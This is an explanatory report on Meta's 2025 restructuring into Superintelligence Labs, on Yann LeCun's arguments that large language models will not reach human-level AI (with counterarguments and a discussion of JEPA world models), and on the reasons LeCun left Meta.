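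Later reports gave higher figures. *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025) cites Wired's reporting that one year's pay could reach $100 million and that Zuckerberg had offered some people $300 million over four years, an average of $75 million a year. The largest reported offer was $1.5 billion to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Tulloch turned it down in the summer but had joined Meta by October, on terms that neither side has made public.

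Altman had reasons to talk about large sums, since he was losing people and the figures let him present those who stayed as loyal to a cause. He wrote to his staff that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries." But OpenAI's alarm was real. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the losses to a burglary, and the company began to revise its own pay.

Meta's published accounts don't include any of the individual figures, but they show that the hiring was expensive. Li told investors in July that pay would be the second-largest cause of Meta's rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because the company would be paying the 2025 recruits for a full year. In October she said growth in pay had sped up, "driven by technical hires, particularly AI talent". Her statements support the reports of very large offers but don't confirm any particular one.

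### From one division to four groups

In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, one of the seven hires from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new lab. Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, describes Zhao as a co-author of the original ChatGPT paper and one of more than 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had co-founded the lab and been its lead scientist "from day one". LeCun remained chief scientist at FAIR, where he would report to Wang.

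On 19 August Wang divided MSL into four groups:

- **TBD Lab**, under Wang himself, would train Meta's largest models. The initials stand for "to be determined".
- **FAIR**, under Rob Fergus as director and LeCun as chief scientist, would continue long-term research.
- **Products and Applied Research**, under Friedman, would put models into Meta's apps.
- **MSL Infrastructure**, under the engineering executive Aparna Ramani, would run the computing systems and data centres.

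In a memo quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025), Wang told employees that superintelligence was coming and that, to take it seriously, Meta had to organise around the areas that mattered most.

The old Llama organisation lost the most from the change. Wang dissolved AGI Foundations and spread its members among the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups. Glover noted that Wang did not list TBD Lab among their destinations. Al-Dahle moved to "strategic MSL initiatives", according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, and Hayes had already left to run Meta's social network Threads. The same article cites a report by The Information that named five people who would lead the work in TBD Lab. Four of them (Rae, Yu, Ren and Sun) were on Zuckerberg's June list, and the fifth, Ruoming Pang,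 had come from Apple.

FAIR continued, but its role changed. In April, LeCun had argued that having a separate product group freed FAIR to concentrate on its own long-term programme. Wang's plan did not rule out that programme, but he also wanted FAIR to be an "innovation engine" for MSL and to feed its research directly into TBD Lab's LLM training runs.

TBD Lab worked under conditions much like those FAIR's researchers once had. Zuckerberg said it had a flat structure and no deadlines from above, and compared it to "a group science project" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). The Decoder reports that the lab worked almost entirely apart from the rest of Meta but had full access to the company's computing infrastructure.

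Zuckerberg explained this arrangement to investors in July. Hundreds or thousands of engineers can improve Instagram at once, he said, because each can test a separate change without understanding the whole system. But for leading research on superintelligence, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". Wang had given him similar advice in an April memo.

The August change was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, by The Information's count. At the same time, Meta froze hiring into MSL and transfers within it, except where Wang approved them. A Meta spokesperson called the freeze "basic organizational planning". Glover reports that some of Meta's longer-serving researchers had already threatened to quit or had left. Proulx told Goldman he was not worried, because a fast-moving field forces companies to change direction often. Daniel Newman, who runs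 the research firm Futurum Group, expected the new team to need time to settle before it could produce competitive models.

### The October cuts

On 22 October Wang told employees that MSL would cut about 600 jobs, roughly one in six, leaving about 3,000 people. According to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025), the cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Wang encouraged those affected to apply for other jobs at Meta, and the company expected most of them to find one.

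Wang justified the smaller team as a way to move faster. He wrote that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would carry more responsibility. Axios reported that Meta had concluded its older AI efforts were too bureaucratic.

Meta probably didn't cut the 600 jobs mainly to save money. Even if each job had cost $1 million a year, the cuts would have saved $600 million a year, less than 1% of Meta's capital expenditure for 2025. Meta was also still hiring for TBD Lab, whose latest arrivals included Tulloch and Ananya Kumar, a research scientist from OpenAI.

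But Wang's reason does not explain why Meta cut only the older teams. If the aim was just to have fewer people in each discussion, Meta could have trimmed every group. Instead it exempted TBD Lab, which included many of the highly paid recent hires, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). That choice follows from Zuckerberg's view that a small group should do the most important work, and it suggests that he and Wang valued the older teams less.

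Axios gives only the total staff losses for the three groups, so FAIR's share is harder to establish. In six months FAIR had gone from a separate laboratory to one of four groups under Wang, and it was required to help the LLM lab. It had also lost staff while that lab grew.

Five days after the cuts, Meta moved Vishal Shah, who had led its virtual-reality "metaverse" project for four years, to run AI products under Friedman. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) described the move as a sign that the company was still working out how to structure its teams.

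### What Meta spent

Researchers' pay was large, but Meta spent far more on computing. At the start of 2025 it planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure. By the spring it forecast capital expenditure of $64 billion to $72 billion for the year. It raised the lower end to $66 billion in July and $70 billion in October. Capital expenditure had been about $39 billion in 2024 and $28 billion in 2023.

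Meta had set the $72 billion upper end of its 2025 spending forecast by the spring, before MSL existed, and did not change it afterwards. Zuckerberg had already planned most of that year's large increase in spending while GenAI was still building Llama, so the new division did not cause the increase, though it gave him different people to use the computers.

Not all the money was for superintelligence. The forecast covered all of Meta's servers, data centres and networks, including those used to rank posts and choose advertisements, although Fortune (2025) described it as "$72 billion of promised AI investment". Li told investors that Meta could measure a strong return on the AI used for ranking and advertising, but she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026. Meta reports results for its apps and for its hardware business, Reality Labs, and gives no separate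 figure for MSL.

Meta's largest projects for training models were two data centre clusters, Prometheus and Hyperion. Zuckerberg said in July that Prometheus would start operating in 2026 and would probably be the world's first cluster of more than one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He said Hyperion would grow to as much as five gigawatts over several years. Projects of this size led Meta to seek outside money despite its large profits. The Financial Times reported in June that Meta was seeking $29 billion from private investment firms, and Li confirmed in July that the company was exploring ways to develop data centres with financial partners.

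On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held on 29 October, Zuckerberg made his fullest case for the spending. He argued that because nobody knew whether superintelligence was a few years away or much further, Meta should build capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, the company could use the extra capacity to improve its apps and advertising. In the worst case, it would build more slowly until it needed everything it had already built.

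This is a reasonable hedge for a company whose main business can absorb so much computing power. It works less well for servers than for buildings, because servers lose value sooner, whether or not Meta has a good use for them. Li had said in July that a growing share of the spending was going on shorter-lived assets. She expected depreciation to rise sharply in 2026.

Meta's shares fell by about 11% the day after it reported its quarterly results in October, although revenue had risen 26% from a year earlier. Net income had dropped to $2.7 billion because of a one-time, non-cash tax charge; without it, the figure would have been $18.6 billion. The outlook for costs was more worrying. Expenses had grown 32%, faster than revenue, and Li warned that they would grow at a significantly faster rate in 2026. She also expected the increase in capital expenditure to be "notably larger" than in 2025.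 Zuckerberg told investors that MSL already had "the highest talent density in the industry", but Meta had not yet released a model from the lab.

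## Why did LeCun think large language models would not lead to human-level AI?

In May 2025, a few weeks before Zuckerberg hired Wang and began recruiting the builders of rival LLMs, Meta's chief AI scientist was advising researchers not to work on LLMs. LeCun had believed for years that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, and in an interview that month he said, "This is just not going to happen." Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of the interview.

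### An older argument than Meta's new lab

LeCun set out his alternative in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). He began by observing that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a machine-learning system needs a vast number of examples and trials and still drives less reliably. He attributed the difference to the world models that people and animals have. A learner driver knows that taking a bend too fast is dangerous without having to skid off it, but a system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to find out.

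He proposed a machine in which one module suggests actions, a world model predicts their results, and a third module scores those results, so that the machine can choose the best plan before it acts. He did not claim to have invented these parts, and engineers had used predictive models to control machines since the 1950s. Meta promoted the idea, previewing it in the Meta AI blog post *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* before the paper came out.

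The paper's introduction is about machine learning in general, but LeCun criticised LLMs by name elsewhere. In an essay summarised by The Decoder, he and the AI researcher Jake Browning argued that LLMs could not lead to human-like AI. In October 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote on X that their limited reasoning and planning "will not be fixed by making them bigger" and training them on more data. In the slides for his March 2024 Harvard talk, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he called LLMs "doomed" but still recommended them for drafting text and helping to write code.

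### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. It applies to "auto-regressive" models such as LLMs, which build on their own earlier tokens. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. LeCun acknowledged in posts on X that better training makes e smaller, but he thought that it could never remove the problem. A page of Japanese notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts. For an even chance of a correct 1,000-token answer, e would have to be about 0.0007, and for 100,000 tokens it would have to be a hundred times smaller.

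The calculation is right, but it assumes that every token carries the same risk and that errors are independent. LeCun did not state the second condition on his 2024 slide, but he added "assuming independence of errors" in his September 2025 slides for *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025). Real text meets neither condition. Most tokens finish a word or follow a rule of grammar, and a good model rarely gets them wrong. The risk is concentrated in a few decisions, such as which method to try. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten decisions with a 1% risk each and the rest is safe, it will be right about 90% of the time.

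The formula also assumes that a model never corrects its errors. A model can notice a wrong step, fix it and still reach the right answer, so only the errors it leaves unfixed should count. If it fixed 95% of its errors, the rate of unfixed errors would fall from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer would rise from 0.004% to about 61%.

Outside checks help even more. A computer can run a program or verify a formal proof, so a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 99%. LeCun accepts the principle and said in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, that programs and mathematical proofs can be run and checked, and that developers can design a system to rate its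 own output.

In a weaker version of the argument, a model's mistakes lead it into text unlike its training data, where nobody should expect it to do well. One participant in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that text can be statistically unusual in this way and still be coherent and true. The formula cannot determine how well models recover from their mistakes, so this has to be tested by experiment.

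### Search and planning

LeCun also objects that LLMs do not plan. An LLM performs a fixed number of computing steps for each token, however hard the question. People facing a new problem imagine several courses of action, predict where each would lead and look for one that reaches the goal. LeCun told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no such search.

Reasoning models partly overcome the limit of a fixed number of steps, because every token of intermediate work adds computation, and a model can use much more of it on a hard problem than on an easy one. Some systems also produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun described these as "no longer pure LLMs" and called their search "very primitive". The distinction is fair, but it greatly narrows his claim. OpenAI and Google were already selling reasoning models when Meta set out to catch them, so his argument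 against LLMs that do no search doesn't apply to what those companies were building.

LeCun also claims that a machine should search among abstract representations of a situation rather than strings of words. This distinction would matter less if an LLM had learned its own world model. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which an agent can run forward to compare actions, from implicit ones, where the predictive knowledge is spread through a network's learned representations. An LLM could have an implicit world model with no separate component that an engineer could identify, though that model might still predict the behavior of physical objects poorly.

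LeCun made a more practical complaint to Manyika, that training cannot cover everything people might ask. Developers pay experts to write example answers, which is the work Scale sells, but the number of possible questions is unlimited. A model that seemed brilliant can fail on a slightly different version of a question it was trained on. Automatic checking solves much of this problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but it helps little in subjects where only a person can judge.

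### The four-year-old

LeCun often compares the text that an LLM learns from with what a small child has seen. His slides from 2024 and 2025 give the inputs:

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Total text** | 0.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
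| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| **Total seen by the child** | 11 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

The child's lead shrank from more than fifty times to about 1.2 times between the two talks, because LLM developers were using more text and LeCun had cut his estimate for each nerve fibre tenfold. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that the two amounts were about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He was still using the comparison that November, when Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported his conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His conclusion stayed much the same as the ratio fell from fifty to one, so the ratio cannot be what supports it.

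Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At LeCun's rate of 2 megabytes per second, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes, as much as a couple of hundred novels. LeCun agrees that video is redundant, but thinks it is full of evidence about how the world works, from which children learn about gravity and motion without anyone labelling anything. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the quality of the data, which a byte count can't support. His own method discards most visual detail as unpredictable, so he can hardly count all of it as knowledge. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up with human intelligence. This suggests that vision isn't necessary, though contact with the physical world may be, since blind people still touch things and move around.

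The comparison does show how inefficiently LLMs learn. By LeCun's estimate, a person would need about 400,000 years to read what a large model has read, yet children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that. But his conclusion is only about text, and he has a separate argument against the many current models that also learn from images and sound.

### The trouble with predicting every detail

LeCun considers text unusually easy to predict. Because an LLM's vocabulary is finite, the model can give every token a probability of coming next, without having to name the one correct word. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

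A developer could instead have the model produce a single frame and penalise it by the squared difference from the real one. Suppose that a pixel will turn out black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. If the model predicts p, its average penalty is:

½p² + ½(1 − p)²

The average penalty is 0.5 if the model predicts either black or white, but only 0.25, the lowest possible, if it predicts grey (0.5). Training therefore teaches the model to predict grey, even though grey never occurs. Across a whole frame, the same effect produces a blur. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room, where the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view.

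Modern video generators avoid the blur. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a plausible image in small steps, and each run ends in one definite picture. For the pixel described above, it would produce black about half the time and white the other half. The blur comes from training a model to give one best guess under squared error, which pixel prediction doesn't require. LeCun's claim on a 2025 slide that generative architectures "DO NOT Work for Images and video" is wrong if it means that they can't make convincing video.

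LeCun has a better case on physics. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 works on world models published up to June 2026. It found that generated worlds could replace traditional simulators for some interactive uses, but that objects still appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift over time, and collisions look wrong. Wang, Deng and colleagues attribute these errors to the models learning what videos tend to look like rather than the laws that govern the things in them.

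Most researchers have not taken this as a reason to adopt LeCun's approach. Of the 163 papers in the survey that built a system, 63 used diffusion and only five used his approach. The survey concentrated on systems that generate visual output, so it understates how common his approach is.

### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions about a summary of the scene and not about the pixels. It is trained in four steps:

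1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present observation into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. A second encoder, often a copy of the first, does the same for the future observation, or for a part of the scene that the first encoder could not see.
3. A predictor takes the first representation, together with any action the system is considering, and predicts the second.
4. The loss, or training penalty, measures the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, and training adjusts the networks to reduce it.

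No part of the system has to redraw the scene, so if someone drops a bottle of water, the encoders can keep the fact that it falls and leave out the path of each droplet. LeCun compares this to predicting the pressure of a gas without knowing where every molecule is.

A system with this design can get a perfect score without learning anything. If the encoders turn every scene into the same list of zeros, the predictor only has to output zeros, and the distance is always zero. Researchers call this "collapse", and preventing it is the main technical difficulty with JEPA.

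One remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first and to stop the loss from adjusting it directly. This works in practice, though LeCun concedes in his slides that "we don't completely understand why". Another is to freeze an encoder already trained for a different purpose, which rules out collapse but limits the system to the information that encoder captures. A third is to add a penalty for representations that do not vary enough.

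### V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

FAIR's largest test of the idea while LeCun was at Meta was V-JEPA 2, which appeared in June 2025, the month of the Scale deal. The researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. It then did well at recognising movements in short clips, scoring 77.3% accuracy on a standard test. It also set a record for predicting what people in kitchen videos would do next, although its first five guesses included the right action only about 40% of the time.

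The team then trained a version that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. They ran it on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data, and the arms picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. The researchers set each task by showing the system a picture of the desired result, and it looked for movements that would bring the scene closer to that picture.

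This is good evidence that watching video can prepare a machine to act with very little practice, which is the core of LeCun's case. But the tasks were simple, and the arms still failed at least one in five pick-and-place attempts and took about 16 seconds per action. They also needed a picture of the goal, which someone who wants a clean kitchen doesn't usually have. The researchers had to connect V-JEPA 2 to an LLM for it to answer questions about videos.

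In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, addressed collapse with a much smaller system. The model has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It learns from recordings of images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. Its loss has two parts, the prediction error and a penalty that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. To calculate the penalty, the system tests whether the representations' values along each of 1,024 random directions follow a bell curve. An encoder that gave every scene the same representation would fail all the tests.

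To plan, LeWorldModel encodes the current scene and a picture of the goal, tries out many sequences of actions in its predictor, and keeps improving the ones that end nearest the goal. The team tested it on four simulated tasks:

- **Pushing a block into position:** it beat both DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder, and PLDM, an earlier JEPA trained from scratch. Its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's.
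- **Moving a two-jointed arm:** it again beat both.
- **Moving a cube with a robot arm in 3D:** it did slightly worse than DINO-WM.
- **Walking between two rooms:** it lost to both, although this was the simplest task. The authors suspect that so simple a world does not vary enough to fill the spread of representations that the penalty demands.

It also planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. When the researchers made objects jump to a new place in a recording, the model's prediction error rose sharply, but a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. The model had evidently learned something about how objects move. However, it can plan only a short way ahead, it needs recordings that cover the situations it will face, and all four tasks were simulations.

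LeWorldModel also has the weakness LeCun attributes to LLMs. It predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so its errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. Maes and colleagues deal with this by having the system carry out only the first few planned actions before it observes the real scene and plans again. An LLM-based programming agent does much the same when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. If checking against reality is an adequate answer for a world model, error accumulation alone does not rule out LLMs reaching human-level AI.

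### How the thesis has fared in 2026

In 2026 LLM-based systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This refutes several of LeCun's specific claims. On his 2024 slides, he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators among the things that auto-regressive LLMs are not good for. The results also contradict his error formula, which implies that an LLM could almost never produce a correct long proof or large program. He had written that the fault was "not fixable (without a major redesign)", but these systems still produce their text one token at a time.

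His 2023 post on X holds up slightly better. He wrote that bigger models and more data would not fix LLMs' reasoning. Besides increasing size and data, developers trained models on problems with checkable answers and let them work longer on each one.

LeCun has adjusted his position. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). According to ifeng's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he thinks LLMs excel at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. But it is hard to call a proof predictable when mathematicians had failed to find it for decades. The reason he gave Manyika, that a computer can check proofs and programs, explains the success better.

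LeCun can also reply that mathematics is just another narrow skill. He reminded Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and nobody takes that for general intelligence. But the comparison understates the range of LLMs, because a chess computer can only play chess, while the same LLM can prove a theorem, write a program and explain a contract.

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. In Seoul, he said that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He also pointed out that there are still no "Level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. He has used these examples since at least 2024, and the mathematical results do not contradict them. They fit Moravec's paradox, the observation that things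 people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

Neither example is a clean test of LLMs, though. Level 5 is a very demanding standard that a 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice would not meet either. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, within areas their operators have chosen. Household robots also need good hands, cheap hardware and a lot of training data, so their absence may not be due to the lack of a world model. JEPA has not produced a domestic robot either.

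The evidence for LeCun's alternative still comes mostly from small experiments. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study in October 2026 claiming that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If that holds up, it supports LeCun's view that scale is a wasteful way to learn about the world, but it does not show that the small model can do anything an LLM cannot.

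The 2026 results don't settle his central prediction, because the answer depends on what counts as human-level AI. No LLM can cope in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a child can, and he may be right that none will on its own. But LLM-based systems have come much closer to doing intellectual work as well as skilled people do than his arguments implied they could.

World models and LLMs may end up being combined. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company AMI Labs, proposed in Seoul that robots should combine a world model with a "vision-language-action" model, which quickly turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers usually build these models on top of a language model. Garrido cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, according to 김 (2026), *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. If the combination works, it would support LeCun's belief that robots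 need world models, but not his advice to avoid LLMs.

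## How did LeCun come to leave, and what reasons has he given?

LeCun agreed to start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 on the condition that he could keep his post at New York University, that he would not have to move to California, and that the laboratory would make its research public. Zuckerberg accepted, according to *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, an interview with LeCun by the Financial Times journalist Melissa Heikkilä. When LeCun left twelve years later, he still had his university post and his home in New Jersey, but he had a new manager, his laboratory had a new purpose, and its researchers were complaining about new restrictions on what they could publish.

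### A new manager and a second chief scientist

Until the summer of 2025, LeCun reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. The reorganisation put him under Wang, according to Smith and SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). Neither gives a date for the change, but it must have happened between 30 June, when Zuckerberg placed FAIR in Wang's division, and late July, when Meta named Shengjia Zhao the new lab's chief scientist and it was publicly known that LeCun reported to Wang.

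Before Wang, LeCun had reported to Cox, who ran products and was not a researcher either. Unlike Cox, Wang also led the work LeCun disagreed with. From August, Wang personally ran TBD Lab, which was to build Meta's largest LLMs, so he had to decide between its needs and FAIR's.

Zhao's appointment confused people outside the company because Meta now seemed to have two chief AI scientists. LeCun replied on LinkedIn on Friday 25 July that his job had always been long-term research and "building the next AI paradigms". "My role and FAIR's mission are unchanged," he wrote. Zuckerberg and Wang both confirmed that his role had not changed, according to Business Insider's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role* (2025).

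LeCun was right about his role, which had not included managing Meta's LLM work. His description of FAIR's mission was out of date within four weeks, when Wang asked FAIR in August to supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) summarizes Wang's plan and lists TBD Lab's subjects as pre-training, reasoning, post-training and "omni" models (which handle several kinds of input and output), but does not include world models.

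### Publishing and resources

That autumn The Information reported that Meta had begun requiring an extra review before FAIR could publish its research. Two people familiar with the matter described the rule, and six said that some members of FAIR felt it restricted their freedom to share their work. Meta was also pushing the laboratory to contribute more to products and spend less time on publications, which can help competitors.

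The change affected the third of LeCun's 2013 conditions. Two of The Information's sources said the change bothered him so much that in September he "mused to colleagues" that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds, from the same report, that Zhao's appointment was part of the reason.

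Other outlets slightly overstated the story when they repeated it. heise online's *FAIR* says LeCun was considering leaving Meta, although The Information's sources spoke only of his giving up a post. A passing remark recalled by two unnamed people is weak evidence that he planned to leave, but it does suggest that he was unhappy roughly two months before the news of his departure came out.

A Meta spokesperson told The Information that research was one of the main pillars of the new division and that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. This doesn't contradict the report, because an extra review can delay a paper or discourage someone from writing it without anyone forbidding it. LeCun does not mention the rule among his reasons in the Financial Times interview, so the evidence that it mattered to his decision comes from what others said.

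The reports about resources are vaguer. Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years* quotes Bloomberg as reporting that LeCun "had difficulty getting resources for his projects" while Meta concentrated on models to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that he had "clashed with others internally". Neither passage gives the amount of computing power or money he asked for, or identifies who refused it.

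The claim about resources is plausible, because former employees told Fortune in April that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. But nobody has quantified the shortage. FAIR also lost people in Wang's job cuts in October, including some of its senior directors, according to SiliconANGLE.

### The announcement

On 11 November the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta and was in early talks to raise money for his own company (*Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit*). It cited people familiar with his conversations. LeCun declined to comment, and Meta did not immediately respond.

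LeCun had evidently decided to leave by the time the news leaked, but he had not chosen that week to announce it. The leaked report "basically pushed us to accelerate the calendar," he told Heikkilä. His announcement came four weeks after the October cuts, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection because the leak helped set the date.

The Next Web (2026) reports that LeCun went to Zuckerberg's office in November and told him he was leaving. It doesn't give the exact date, so it is unclear whether LeCun told Zuckerberg before the newspaper reported it.

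Eight days after the leak, LeCun confirmed in a Facebook post that he was "planning to leave Meta after 12 years". He also posted the announcement on LinkedIn and Threads and sent a memo to colleagues.

This confirmation came on Wednesday 19 November, although Fortune (2025) dates it to 18 November. *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025), an AFP report carried by Channels TV, dates the Facebook post to the 19th. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025), published the same day and based on a copy of the memo, also says he made the announcement on Wednesday, as does an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

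A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that LeCun was leaving and that Meta would partner with his company, but would not describe the partnership, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years*. Bloomberg's source said the two sides were still settling the details.

LeCun stayed at Meta until the end of the year and criticized LLMs publicly before he left. In an interview released on 15 December by the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he mocked the idea of reaching superintelligence by training LLMs on more synthetic data and hiring thousands of people to "school" them. *EP20* (2025) introduces the interview with his words "It's just never going to work." Supplying people to train LLMs was Scale's main business.

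### What he wrote in November

In his November post, LeCun explained his departure in friendly terms, saying he wanted to continue the AMI research he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR and New York University. He expected the research to be useful in many parts of the economy, and wrote that some of those uses overlapped with Meta's commercial interests but many did not. He therefore saw an independent company as a way to maximize the research's "broad impact".

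The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reports that LeCun also called FAIR's impact "spectacular" and its creation his proudest non-technical achievement. He said he was "extremely grateful" to Zuckerberg, Cox, the chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth and Bosworth's predecessor, Mike Schroepfer, for supporting FAIR and the AMI programme.

LeCun thanked four people for their support "over the last few years". Wang, his manager at the time, was not among them, but he had arrived only in June, so the omission may not have been a slight.

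LeCun had good reasons to be gracious in the post. He still worked for Meta, the terms of its partnership with his company were unsettled, and he was looking for investors, who might have been put off by a public quarrel. The post is therefore poor evidence that there was no quarrel, but it does show that he made the argument about uses outside Meta's business from the beginning.

### What he told the Financial Times

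LeCun gave Heikkilä the interview over lunch in Paris in December, and it appeared on Friday 2 January 2026, a date inferred from Benzinga's *Former Meta Scientist Says Mark Zuckerberg's New AI Chief Is 'Young'*. She describes him as "preparing to leave his longtime employer", so he was still on Meta's staff when he made the remarks that people read as a former employee's attack. He also told her that Meta had "fudged" its Llama 4 results.

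LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He acknowledged that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but said Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research", or with what would attract or repel a researcher.

Wang would probably accept the first part, since he had always stressed that he was not a researcher. The part about attracting researchers is more debatable. Dozens of researchers had left Meta's competitors to join his division that summer, though the pay Meta offered makes it hard to tell how much Wang himself attracted them. Some of the recruits left within months, according to SiliconANGLE. LeCun declined to judge Meta's pay offers, saying, "The future will say whether that was a good idea or not."

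When Heikkilä asked LeCun how he felt about working under Wang, he at first dismissed the question. He said he was used to young colleagues because the average Facebook engineer had been 27, half his age, when he joined. Heikkilä pointed out that those engineers had not been telling him what to do. "Alex isn't telling me what to do either," LeCun answered. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

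In that last sentence, LeCun was denying that Wang had given him any orders, though much of the coverage treated it as defiance of one. A proud man would be expected to deny this, and his denial doesn't settle whether Wang's decisions about FAIR's staff, computers and priorities limited what LeCun could do. But LeCun has not accused Wang of interfering with his own research.

LeCun said that staying at Meta had become politically difficult, in Heikkilä's paraphrase. He said Zuckerberg liked his research on world models, but the people Meta had hired for the superintelligence push were "completely LLM-pilled", slang for fully converted to LLMs. He was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would have preferred him not to tell the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but he said he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong".

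"Politically" here almost certainly means office politics, since LeCun immediately went on to talk about the new recruits. The Decoder mentions reports that national politics had also divided him and Zuckerberg, because LeCun criticised the Trump administration while Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy. LeCun did not bring this up with Heikkilä.

He did not say that anyone had told him to stop criticising LLMs either. His words "I'm sure" and "perhaps" suggest that he was supposing what his colleagues wanted. That was reasonable, since Meta was telling investors and recruits that it would reach superintelligence by building better LLMs while its own chief AI scientist was telling students not to work on them. The December podcast shows that he could still speak freely, though he may have found meetings with his colleagues unpleasant.

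LeCun gave another reason in the interview, though headlines about Wang overshadowed it. He said his work was proving to have potential uses that did not interest Meta, such as in jet engines and heavy industry. He had made the same argument in November, but without examples.

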